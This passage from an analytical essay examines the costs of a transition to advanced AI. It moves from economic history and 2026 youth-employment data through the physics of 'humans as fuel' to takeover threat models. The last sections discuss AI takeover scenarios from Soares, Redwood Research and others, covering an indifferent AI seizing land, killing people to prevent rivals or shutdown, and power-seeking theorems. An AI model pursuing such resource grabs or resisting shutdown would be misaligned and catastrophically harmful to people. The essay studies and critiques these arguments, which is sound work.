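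Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical case of labour-saving technology seriously damaging labour's share ["must look elsewhere"]. That conclusion bears more on whether machines took the workers' income than on whether the transition was painless, since a family lives on what its wages buy. By Allen's figures and by Crafts's, the people who adapted successfully were mostly the children and grandchildren of those the transition had hurt.

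### Wages when machines can do more of the work

The pause ended because new capital still needed workers. Whether that would happen again depends on how much work only people can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a collection of tasks that need different amounts of computation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the mental work people do.) In the model, computing power grows exponentially, so machines become able to do one task after another, starting with those that need the least computation.

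A small example with made-up numbers shows what happens to wages. Take one unit of human labour and nine units of machine capacity, and suppose that a unit of either does a task equally well, but that machines can only do a share m of the tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one is a poor replacement for another (technically, the elasticity of substitution is one half). As long as people are scarcer than machines relative to the tasks that need them, output and the wage are

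Y = 1/(m²/9 + (1 − m)²)

w = ((1 − m)·Y)²

People stop being scarcer than machines when m reaches 90%. After that, some people do the same tasks as machines, and they earn what a machine earns.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
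| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work becomes more valuable because there is more machine output to go with it. Later, too many people crowd into the few remaining tasks and wages fall. Korinek and Suh find the same rise and fall in their full model. In the example, the wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Workers would have seen only rising pay until then, so their own experience would not warn them of the fall.

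More capital delays the fall in wages. With 18 units of machine capacity instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would be 3.3 instead of 1.0. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and capital accumulation, which raises the value of the tasks that people still do. If automation moves quickly enough, wages can fall even if it never becomes complete. In the paper's summary of the scenarios with full automation, wages collapse before automation is complete. The most aggressive scenario reaches full automation within five years.

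A gradual transition therefore helps wages by giving capital time to accumulate, as it eventually did in Victorian Britain. But once machines can do everything, the wage in the example is 1.0 however many machines there are. Wages can keep rising if a long tail of increasingly difficult tasks remains for people, but if that tail is too thin, a slower transition only postpones the collapse in wages. The history of earlier machines is no reason to expect a long tail, because none of those machines could do every task. Economists also disagree about whether people could live on the final wage, with arguments about comparative advantage and what happened to horses when engines replaced them.

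In the example, compensating the losers would also be cheap. At full automation, the machines' owners receive nine of the ten units of output. A one-third tax on that income would give the workers three more units, for a total of 4.0, close to their peak wage. In the nineteenth century, such a tax would have had a serious drawback because, on Allen's account, profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. Under full automation, more investment no longer raises wages, so that objection is much weaker. The example doesn't show whether the owners would agree to pay.

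### Young workers in 2026

The best-known evidence of real harm so far concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

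They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment among exposed young workers was therefore 0.89/1.10, or 81%, of what it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers. This 19% shortfall is the study's headline figure, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

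The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from young workers in exposed occupations quitting or losing their jobs more often than others. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and other economists have suggested several alternatives. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version came out. This now looks unlikely, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also reduces the difference in young people's employment growth between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

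Education matters much more. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9.1 points, and controlling for education, interest rates and remote work together cuts it to 8.0, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret, because something else may have gone wrong for graduates after 2022, or AI may do harm by replacing what people learn at university.

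Remote work is the strongest rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When the two factors were analysed separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in an occupation's exposure to AI predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, and an equally large increase in its exposure to working from home predicted a similar fall. But the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. When the two effects were estimated together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

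The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that in Lambert and Schindler's data, junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Economists at the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, likewise found that youth unemployment began to rise before AI had spread widely. One plausible reason for the decline in hiring is that employers struggle to train beginners remotely. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent effect from AI. In Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*, Nick Bloom, who studies remote work at Stanford, warned against confusing its long-run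 effects with those of the COVID lockdowns.

Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the difference fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson's team measures the number of young people employed, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires, and the payroll data run further into 2026. Both causes may contribute, and regressions struggle to separate them because they affect mostly the same jobs. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces, which made it easier for AI to take them over.

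In judging how painful the transition is, the cause of the gap matters mainly for forecasting. The gap will probably grow as models improve if AI is responsible, but there is less reason to expect that if the cause is remote work. Knowing the cause would still not show how serious the loss is. Payroll records count only the jobs at these firms, so they do not show what happened to the graduates they did not hire. Some may have found equally good work elsewhere within months, and others may have started careers that will pay less for decades. The panel also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

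### The cost of waiting

The losses from both fast and slow transitions are uncertain. Slowing down harms anyone who dies of a disease that a superintelligence would have learned to cure in time. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He did not expect this progress to be instant, because experiments on cells and patients take time no matter how clever the planner is.

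About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean losing about 0.7% of the people alive, and fewer if it could prevent only some. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay is worth it when it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. If two years of safety work would reduce that chance from 10% to 5%, the delay would save 5% of people on average while at most 1.5% died waiting, so it would clearly be worth it. If the same reduction took 20 years, nearly 15% could die waiting, and the delay would not be worth it.

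Bostrom (2026) works through calculations of this kind in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", a line Clark (2026) highlights in *Import AI 445*.

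Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. If people have r years left without superintelligence and would have L years with it, then launching it maximises expected years of life as long as the chance p of it killing everyone satisfies

(1 − p)·L > r, or p < 1 − r/L

If r is 40 years and L is 1,400 years, roughly the life expectancy of people who kept a healthy young adult's risk of death forever, p can be as high as 97%. His other models allow for progress in safety and for extra years that may matter less and less. For many settings, the best strategy in these models is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. This fits Amodei's view that extra time is worth more once there are capable models to study.

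The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence only extended remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. A deeper problem is that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that p, the model's risk variable, can stand for the expected share of people killed. A transition that killed 97% of people would be far from painless, and few people would accept it even if they did not know whether they would survive.

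The model also takes a person-affecting stance, on which only the fates of people who already exist count. Bostrom warns that he has set aside the aim of minimising the risk to humanity as a whole, which anyone deciding the best timing all things considered would have to include. With that aim included, if humanity would otherwise go on to have a hundred times as many people as are alive now, a year's delay would be worth it for a reduction in risk of less than 0.01 percentage points. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances, because the race towards superintelligence may kill the people it is supposed to save.

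The acceptable level of risk also differs from person to person. Suppose that superintelligence offered 100 more years of life. By Bostrom's formula, an 80-year-old with 8 years left should accept up to a 92% chance of death, and a 20-year-old with 60 years left should refuse anything above 40%. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept more. If such an actor runs the laboratory, everyone else is exposed to the same risk. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader pointed out that people also want things other than longer lives, such as for their children to be happy or to live in a world they understand.

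### The Gentle Seduction

A transition could avoid all of these losses and still leave nothing that people today would recognise. The science-fiction writer Marc Stiegler imagined such a case in the 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction". It begins with a 25-year-old woman who works with trees and flowers near Mount Rainier, and Jack, who is older and works with computers. She is an ordinary person with no wish to become anything else.

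Over a very long life she accepts one technology after another, including headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality. In a post about the story, Leveau-Vallier (2016) describes how each one worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". By the end her mind has grown so much that she can communicate with aliens.

This transition is painless for her on the definition used here, because she never loses anything she still wants. But it is much less clear that she ever agreed to the transition as a whole, because although she agreed to each step, she would probably have refused the full series at 25.

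A person can agree to every step of a change without agreeing to the overall result. In a 1990 example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a person wears a device that causes pain, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each turn of the dial adds too little pain to notice and earns him $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Every turn looks worth taking, yet he ends up in such agony that he would give up all the money to escape it.

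Quinn's victim regrets the result, whereas Stiegler's heroine is glad of it. Her approval doesn't settle whether the change was good for her, because each technology may also change what she cares about. She would be content with a headband that made her wiser or one that merely stopped her worrying, so her contentment is no evidence of which one she put on. A Hacker News commenter proposed a mirror image of the story, in which equally small and pleasant steps lead humanity into serfdom and hypnosis. The people in that version might feel just as content as Stiegler's heroine.

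The best reply is that growing up works the same way. A five-year-old would reject much of an adult's life and could not understand the rest, but nobody thinks the adult has wronged the child by outgrowing her. If a change of values always cancelled consent, no one could consent to an education. So the objection to the story has to be about how the woman's values change, not just that they change.

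Her consent to the steps would count for more under some conditions. She should know roughly where they lead and be able to stop or go back. It would also help if someone who had not taken the same steps could check on her, and if the people selling each technology did not profit from her wanting the next. A child cannot undo growing up either, but she usually has parents and teachers who have been through it and want her to do well, whereas nobody would have been through a transition to superintelligence before.

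She must also be able to refuse without being ruined. This is easy to overlook in a story about one woman, who can put the headband down and go back to her trees. But each person who accepts a technology makes it harder for others to do without it. If every other forester in the district wears a headband and does the work of ten, one who declines may lose her job, a serious loss caused by a series of changes that everyone else freely agreed to.

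## Humans as fuel, taken literally

A forester who loses her job because her neighbours wear headbands still has air, water and farmland to live on. In the fuel scenario, the machines take those too, and in the most extreme version they also take her body. We can use simple physics to estimate what they would gain from each.

### Four ways to use people

A powerful AI could do at least four things with people:

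- consume their bodies, as fuel or raw material
- put them to work
- take the land, water and sunlight they live on
- remove them as an obstacle, for instance because they might switch it off

Humans are literally used as fuel only if their bodies are consumed. Vinge's captive minds, which run as components of larger systems, provide labour. Displacement, or taking what people live on, counts as using humans as fuel only in a broad sense.

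Different things would protect people in each case. An AI that needs workers has to keep them alive, at least until machines can do the work more efficiently. An AI that would kill people only to prevent interference has no reason to kill those who can't interfere. Displacement is harder to escape because it doesn't depend on anything people do, so being harmless doesn't help.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives three main reasons why people might die after misaligned AIs seize power. Killing people could help the AIs take or keep control, industrial expansion could destroy the human habitat, or the AIs could actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. Redwood thinks the last reason is unlikely, and it falls outside the four uses because people would be part of the AIs' goal rather than a means to it. Redwood mentions breaking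 up the biosphere for energy or material only as one part of industrial expansion, alongside boiling the oceans.

### The batteries of "The Matrix"

In the 1999 film "The Matrix", humans blacken the sky to cut machines off from the Sun, and the machines keep humans in pods and run on their body heat and electricity. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Caruso asked how a misaligned AI could use humans as an energy source within known physics. One reply traced the idea to the film and said it made very little sense. Another suggested the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy from food.

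The Krebs cycle does release energy, but that energy comes from food. According to *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015), an average person needs about 8.4 million joules of food energy a day to support a metabolic rate of about 100 watts (joules per second). Nearly all of this energy leaves the body as heat. Machines that fed a person and captured all of that heat would at best recover the energy in the food.

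Human bodies would be a far worse source of electricity than of heat. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the heat it receives into work, with temperatures in kelvins. For a body at 310 K in a room at 293 K, that is 5.5%, so a person giving off 100 watts of heat could supply at most 5.5 watts of electricity. A power station with an efficiency of 40% would get about 40 watts from burning the same food. Even at the theoretical limit, all 8.2 billion people would provide about 45 gigawatts, or 0.2% of the roughly 20 trillion watts the world now uses.

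The film's machines feed the dead to the living, but this would not sustain the population. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, an archaeological paper, puts the fat and protein in a 66 kg man at 143,771 kilocalories. That would feed one person for 72 days, so each person in the pods would need five bodies a year, and the population would halve about every seven weeks. The film also gives the machines a form of fusion power, which would make the pods unnecessary.

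A story in which the machines used their captives' brains for computing would avoid this objection, because the food would then power thought. But the captives would be labour rather than fuel, and the machines would no longer need that labour once their own chips could do the same work using less energy.

### What a body would yield

Killing people and burning them would release the energy stored in their bodies, but only once. The archaeologists' estimate of the food energy in one body comes to about 600 megajoules. Complete burning releases somewhat more energy than digestion, because the body excretes part of the energy in protein, so 750 megajoules is a generous estimate for burning. That is about the energy in 23 litres of petrol. Boiling off the body's water would use perhaps 100 megajoules of that.

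All 8.2 billion people together would hold about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules, enough to run the world economy for three and a half days at its present rate of energy use. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives the sunlight Earth intercepts as about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the same energy arrives from the Sun every 35 seconds.

Even this estimate is probably too high, since many of the 8.2 billion people are children. Another estimate uses the carbon in human bodies. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts it at about 60 million tonnes. Schramski and colleagues count 35 gigajoules (billion joules) per tonne of carbon in living matter, which gives 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 12 seconds of sunlight. Their conversion suits wood better than fat, which holds more energy per tonne of carbon, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

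Nate Soares objects to this kind of comparison because an AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere. He argues that the biosphere is worth collecting if it holds more energy than it takes to collect. He is right that a small energy source can still be worth using, but bodies are a poor source by his test. A lorry that burns 30 litres of diesel per 100 km would use up one body's energy in about 70 km. It could collect more energy than it used in a city, but not by driving out to a remote farm for one family. This estimate assumes that nobody resists.

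An AI would gain much more energy by cutting people off from the power grid than by using their bodies as fuel. World energy use comes to about 2,500 watts per person, 25 times what the body uses. *Life's Energy and Information* finds a similar gap by weight, with humanity using 43 watts per kilogram of body weight, compared with a typical 1.5 watts per kilogram for the body alone. An AI that diverted one person's share of the energy supply would gain more in four days than it would by burning that person, and it would keep gaining energy after that.

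The case for using human bodies as raw material is slightly better than the case for using them as fuel. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas considers microscopic robots with diamond-like parts, which would need a great deal of carbon. Carbon makes up about 23% of a human body by weight but only 0.032% of the Earth's crust, so it is about 700 times as concentrated in the body. Flesh also supplies energy for its own processing, while rock supplies almost none.

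But all living things have those properties, and so does coal. Coal burns well, and by Freitas's figures the world's coal contains 10,000 to 20,000 billion tonnes of carbon, at least 160,000 times as much as all human bodies. Human bodies contain almost no silicon or aluminium, so they would be nearly worthless as material for machines made mainly of either element.

### Burning everything alive

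Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 80% of it and humans about one part in 9,000. At 35 gigajoules per tonne of carbon, all life holds about 2 × 10²² joules. That would run the present world economy for about 30 years, but it equals only about 30 hours of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. The carbon estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.7, so the equivalent in sunlight ranges from roughly 18 to 52 hours. Some of the energy would be hard to reach, because most bacteria by mass live deep underground.

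Freitas's total is 10²³ joules, about five times as large. He used an older estimate with twice as much carbon, which explains part of the difference. He also seems to have multiplied the weight of living matter, including its water, by the energy in a kilogram of wood, which would explain the rest.

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day, though he warned that he had not checked the figure for years. It is about right, at least for land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that life on land contains 470 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3.2 kg per square metre, which would yield about 110 megajoules if burned. If sunlight at ground level averages 180 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds, a day brings about 16 megajoules, which makes the ratio about seven to one. Freitas gets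 ten to one by counting only visible light over an eight-hour day.

His estimate would be far off for the oceans, which hold only about 6 billion tonnes of living carbon, spread over more than twice the area of the land. The life in a square metre of ocean would yield about 0.6 megajoules, less than an hour's sunlight.

Even on land the advantage disappears quickly, because a forest can be burned only once, while a solar panel keeps producing electricity. If a furnace turns 40% of the heat from burning into electricity and a panel turns 20% of sunlight into electricity, the forest on an average square metre yields 44 megajoules of electricity. A panel of the same area yields about 3 megajoules a day, so it overtakes the fire in two weeks. An AI in a great hurry might still want to burn the forest first, but over any longer period it would get more electricity by using the ground for solar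 panels.

Heat also limits how fast machines could consume the biosphere. Freitas was studying "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying robots turn all living matter into more of themselves. If each robot copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing else slowed them, the descendants of a single robot could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours. But chemical processing gives off heat, and Freitas expected the robots to release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. To limit the extra warming to 4°C, they would have to spread the conversion over about 20 months, or about half that using Bar-On's smaller estimate of the biosphere's mass.

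Freitas found this reassuring, because robots that worked faster would run hotter and people would detect them sooner. That is a good argument about a laboratory accident, but it is much less reassuring if the robots belong to an AI that already controls the institutions meant to respond. More important for people, machines that never touched a living thing would also give off heat.

### How much heat the Earth could take

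Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of that heat by radiating it into space. The rate of radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so if the surface warms by 1%, or about 3°C, it radiates about 4% more.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to estimate how much energy a civilisation could release before its planet became uninhabitable. Their balance equation is

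S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share that the planet reflects (0.3), Q is waste heat per square metre, T is surface temperature, σ is a physical constant and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. Sunlight contributes 238 watts per square metre. World energy use contributes 0.04, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Starting from today's average of 288 K, the waste heat that would cause a warming of ΔT is

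Q = 238 × [(1 + ΔT/288)⁴ − 1]

For 12 degrees of warming, the term in brackets is (300/288)⁴ − 1, or 0.177, so Q is 42 watts per square metre. That is about 1,050 times today's figure, or just over ten doublings. Balbi and Lingam take three thresholds from earlier research, and the same calculation gives the number of doublings needed to reach each one.

| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings |
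| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity, in some models | 20 | about 510 | 9 |
| 12°C | Heat stress makes large regions uninhabitable for humans | 42 | about 1,050 | 10 |
| 42°C | Earth may begin to lose its water | 172 | about 4,300 | 12 |

If energy use grew by 2% a year, close to its average in the industrial era, ten doublings would take 350 years. A machine economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same level in ten years.

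The estimate is crude because the model treats the Earth as a single point and omits convection and changes that would amplify the warming, such as extra water vapour in the air. Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, and it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in the simulations. Such an error barely alters the conclusion, since even if the true warming were three times the model's figure, the thresholds would come less than two doublings sooner.

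A bigger problem is that the equation gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, and the oceans take a long time to warm. At the level of waste heat in the table's last row, warming all the seawater by 42 degrees would take at least 90 years, although the surface would warm much sooner. With yearly doublings, waste heat would reach a lethal level in ten years, but the temperature would take longer to reach one. A few more doublings would shorten the lag considerably.

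The machines might also stop growing, or put their industry in space, where its heat would not reach the ground. They could shade the Earth to cool it, but crops would then get less light. The heat would be little threat to the machines themselves, at least if they resembled Freitas's robots, whose diamond parts would not burn in air below about 870 K.

In The Spectator's summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction story, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. Starting from a single one-watt generator, hourly doubling would reach today's world energy use in 44 hours. Ten hours later it would reach the 12-degree level of heat output, at which large regions become uninhabitable. Shortages of material would surely slow this growth. Boiling the oceans takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, equal to the sunlight Earth intercepts in 650 years. Doing it within a year would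 require 22 doublings of today's energy use, 12 more than it takes to reach the 12-degree level, so most people would die long before the oceans boiled.

Fusion and fossil fuels add new heat to the surface, whereas solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add only about 30% as much heat as the energy they collect, because the extra heat comes only from light that the ground would have reflected. Covering the whole planet with black panels would warm it by at most about 27 degrees, unless the machines also beamed down power from space.

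Solar power would also threaten people by taking up land. With panels that are 20% efficient, supplying today's 20 terawatts would take about 0.4% of the world's land. After eight doublings of energy use, the panels would cover nearly all of it, before waste heat reached even the 6-degree threshold. Farmland would be lost sooner. Crops and pasture take up about a third of all land, and panels covering that third would collect as much energy every hour as all human bodies contain. An AI seeking energy would therefore gain far more by taking farmland than by using people as fuel, and people would starve as a result.

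## Why an indifferent AI would take what humans live on

An AI could collect far more energy from farmland than from human bodies, but this doesn't show that it would take the farmland. Most people could gain something by taking what their neighbours own, and they don't. The argument that a superintelligence would behave differently has four premises:

1. A superintelligence pursues goals that more resources would serve.
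2. People and their habitat contain resources it can use, or people stand in the way of its getting them.
3. It gives human survival no weight, for or against.
4. Taking the resources costs it less than they yield.

If all four are true, and the AI is good at choosing what serves its goals, it takes what humans live on. In Yudkowsky's often-quoted summary, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The argument is much stronger for land and sunlight than for the atoms in human bodies.

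### Soares's case

Soares, who wrote a book on the subject with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, and that harvesting the Sun alone would be fatal. If machines enclosed the Sun to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze, even if they never touched a living thing. He is responding to the objection that the Earth holds only a tiny part of the solar system's energy, so the AI could go elsewhere and leave people alone.

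He also thinks the AI would be in a hurry. The universe's expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would lose some with every delay. A little extra energy at the start might let it reach more of them.

Soares's other reason for expecting the AI to kill people is that, having just built one superintelligence, they could build another that might be a serious rival to it. An AI that controlled every chip factory could remove most of that danger without killing anyone, but Soares thinks killing people would be easier than policing them for ever while they tried to evade its controls.

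Some readers object that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares replies that people keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful. He adds that the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars. The horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them. Likewise, he expects an AI to trade with humans only until it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

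All of this assumes that the AI is indifferent. Soares says so in the post and several times in the comments, where Christiano argues that sparing people would take so few resources that even a very slight preference for it could be enough for the AI to do it.

### Why almost any goal might lead there

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, the same instrumental goals serve very different final goals. If this is true, the premise about resources doesn't require knowing a superintelligence's final goals.

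The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several such intermediate goals in 2008 and called them "basic AI drives". For example, a system whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from destroying it or changing its goal, because either would result in fewer paperclips. More materials and computing power would also help it make paperclips. Other goals can lead to the same intermediate goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Atari games, where staying alive helps both a program that is trying to finish the game and one that only seeks out new screens.

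Bostrom turned Omohundro's list into a general thesis in 2012. He called an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes one of the exceptions, an agent that would do better by changing its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then make deals with it.

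The thesis describes what would help an agent, so we can't infer from it alone how far the agent would go to get it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician could also use more computing power, but would stop far short of consuming the Earth to get it.

### A valley full of farms

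Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave part of the universe alone. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The actions change the regions and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks the plan that maximises

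U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

where each term depends only on the final state of one region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and yields something new. Building solar panels is an example. They prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region never makes an agent worse off if the agent is indifferent to that region and the plan uses only resources that the agent's other plans leave unused.

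In a simple example, an agent has 10 units of energy and cares only about how many paperclips its factory makes. Each paperclip takes one unit of energy. Next to the factory is a valley full of farms. Covering the valley with solar panels would use 3 units of energy and bring in 8, but the farmers would starve. The agent makes 10 paperclips if it leaves the valley alone and 15 if it takes it. Small changes to the example give different results.

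| Version of the example | Value of leaving the valley | Value of taking it | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 10 | 15 | Take |
| Panels bring in only 2 units | 10 | 9 | Leave |
| Factory can make at most 10 paperclips | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Agent values an intact valley as much as 6 paperclips | 16 | 15 | Leave |
| There are 1,000 empty valleys as well | 5,010 | 5,015 | Take |

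The last row illustrates Soares's point about the Sun and the biosphere. With a thousand empty valleys available, the farms are a trivial part of what the agent can get, but the farms are still worth 5 paperclips, and nothing in the agent's goals counts against taking them. The agent can't take every valley at once, since 10 units of energy are enough for only three. But if each valley yields its energy within one round and the agent uses all of it to take more valleys, it can take all 1,001 in seven rounds, so leaving the farms until last would give the farmers only a little more time.

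Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that taking the valley does no harm to the agent's goal, but the agent has a reason to take it only if it can use the extra energy. Many ordinary goals, such as making ten paperclips or proving one theorem, have a limit. Bostrom has argued that even these might not be safe, because an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had counted correctly. That worry applies to an AI that tries to make success as probable as possible, however small the improvement, but not to one that stops when it is sure enough.

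The farmers in the example also can't fight back. Suppose instead that they could, and that taking their valley gave them a chance q of destroying the agent before it made any paperclips. With only one valley, the agent should still attack if 15(1 − q) is more than 10, which means a risk below about 33%. With a thousand empty valleys as well, it should attack only if 5,015(1 − q) is more than 5,010, which means a risk below about 0.1%. So abundance elsewhere protects people if attacking them carries even a small risk.

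Leaving people alone can also be dangerous for the agent, because they might build a rival, as Soares worries. If there is a 1% chance that the farmers, left alone, build a machine that destroys the agent, the agent does better to attack whenever its risk from attacking is below about 1.1%. The energy in the valley then hardly affects the decision. So for an AI with access to the whole solar system, the second premise's claim about people standing in the way may matter much more than its claim about their resources.

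Benson-Tilsen and Soares also respond to people who expect intelligent machines to prefer trade to conquest. In their model, an agent trades only as long as trade gains it more than force would. If the farmers could give the agent 6 units of energy to be left alone, it would accept, because the valley is worth only 5 to it. It would stop accepting once better panels raised the valley's value above 6.

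The model is deliberately simple. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, stands outside the world it acts on, and has goals that split neatly by region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that real physics has no such boundaries and that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument convincing. The model is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the conclusion depends on. The valley is safe only if taking it would use more resources than it would provide, or if the agent cares about it, so the farmers are not protected merely because the agent has no use for their deaths.

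### Agents with random goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that resources exist and that the agent's plans depend on them. Later work tries to avoid that assumption by asking what most goals would favour. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

A fork in the road illustrates the idea behind their theorems. The path on the left leads to a single outcome, such as the agent being switched off. The path on the right leads to a choice of three others. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability that it goes right is 75%. If the right-hand path led to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99%. For most goals, the agent therefore does better by keeping its options open, and being switched off would close nearly all of them.

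Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this for Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Their results assume that agents behave optimally, and "most goals" means most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states. Neither assumption describes how companies make AI, because training seldom produces optimal behaviour and developers do not choose goals at random. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that several theorems of this kind give little support to worries about catastrophe.

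In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, but finds that much less follows from this than Bostrom supposed. He imagines an AI called Sia whose desires about how the world should turn out are chosen at random. He proves that for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If her only choice is between taking the valley and leaving it, she is as likely to prefer a world with farms as one with solar panels.

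Gallow does find three biases: Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her current desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no separate bias towards acquiring resources. The preference for leaving less to chance could even protect people, since a violent attempt to take over the world would be a gamble.

A defender of the fuel argument can reply that acquiring resources gives an agent more choices later, so Gallow has conceded the main point. The reply works if taking resources adds to an agent's options without removing any. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, as a large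 supply of money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

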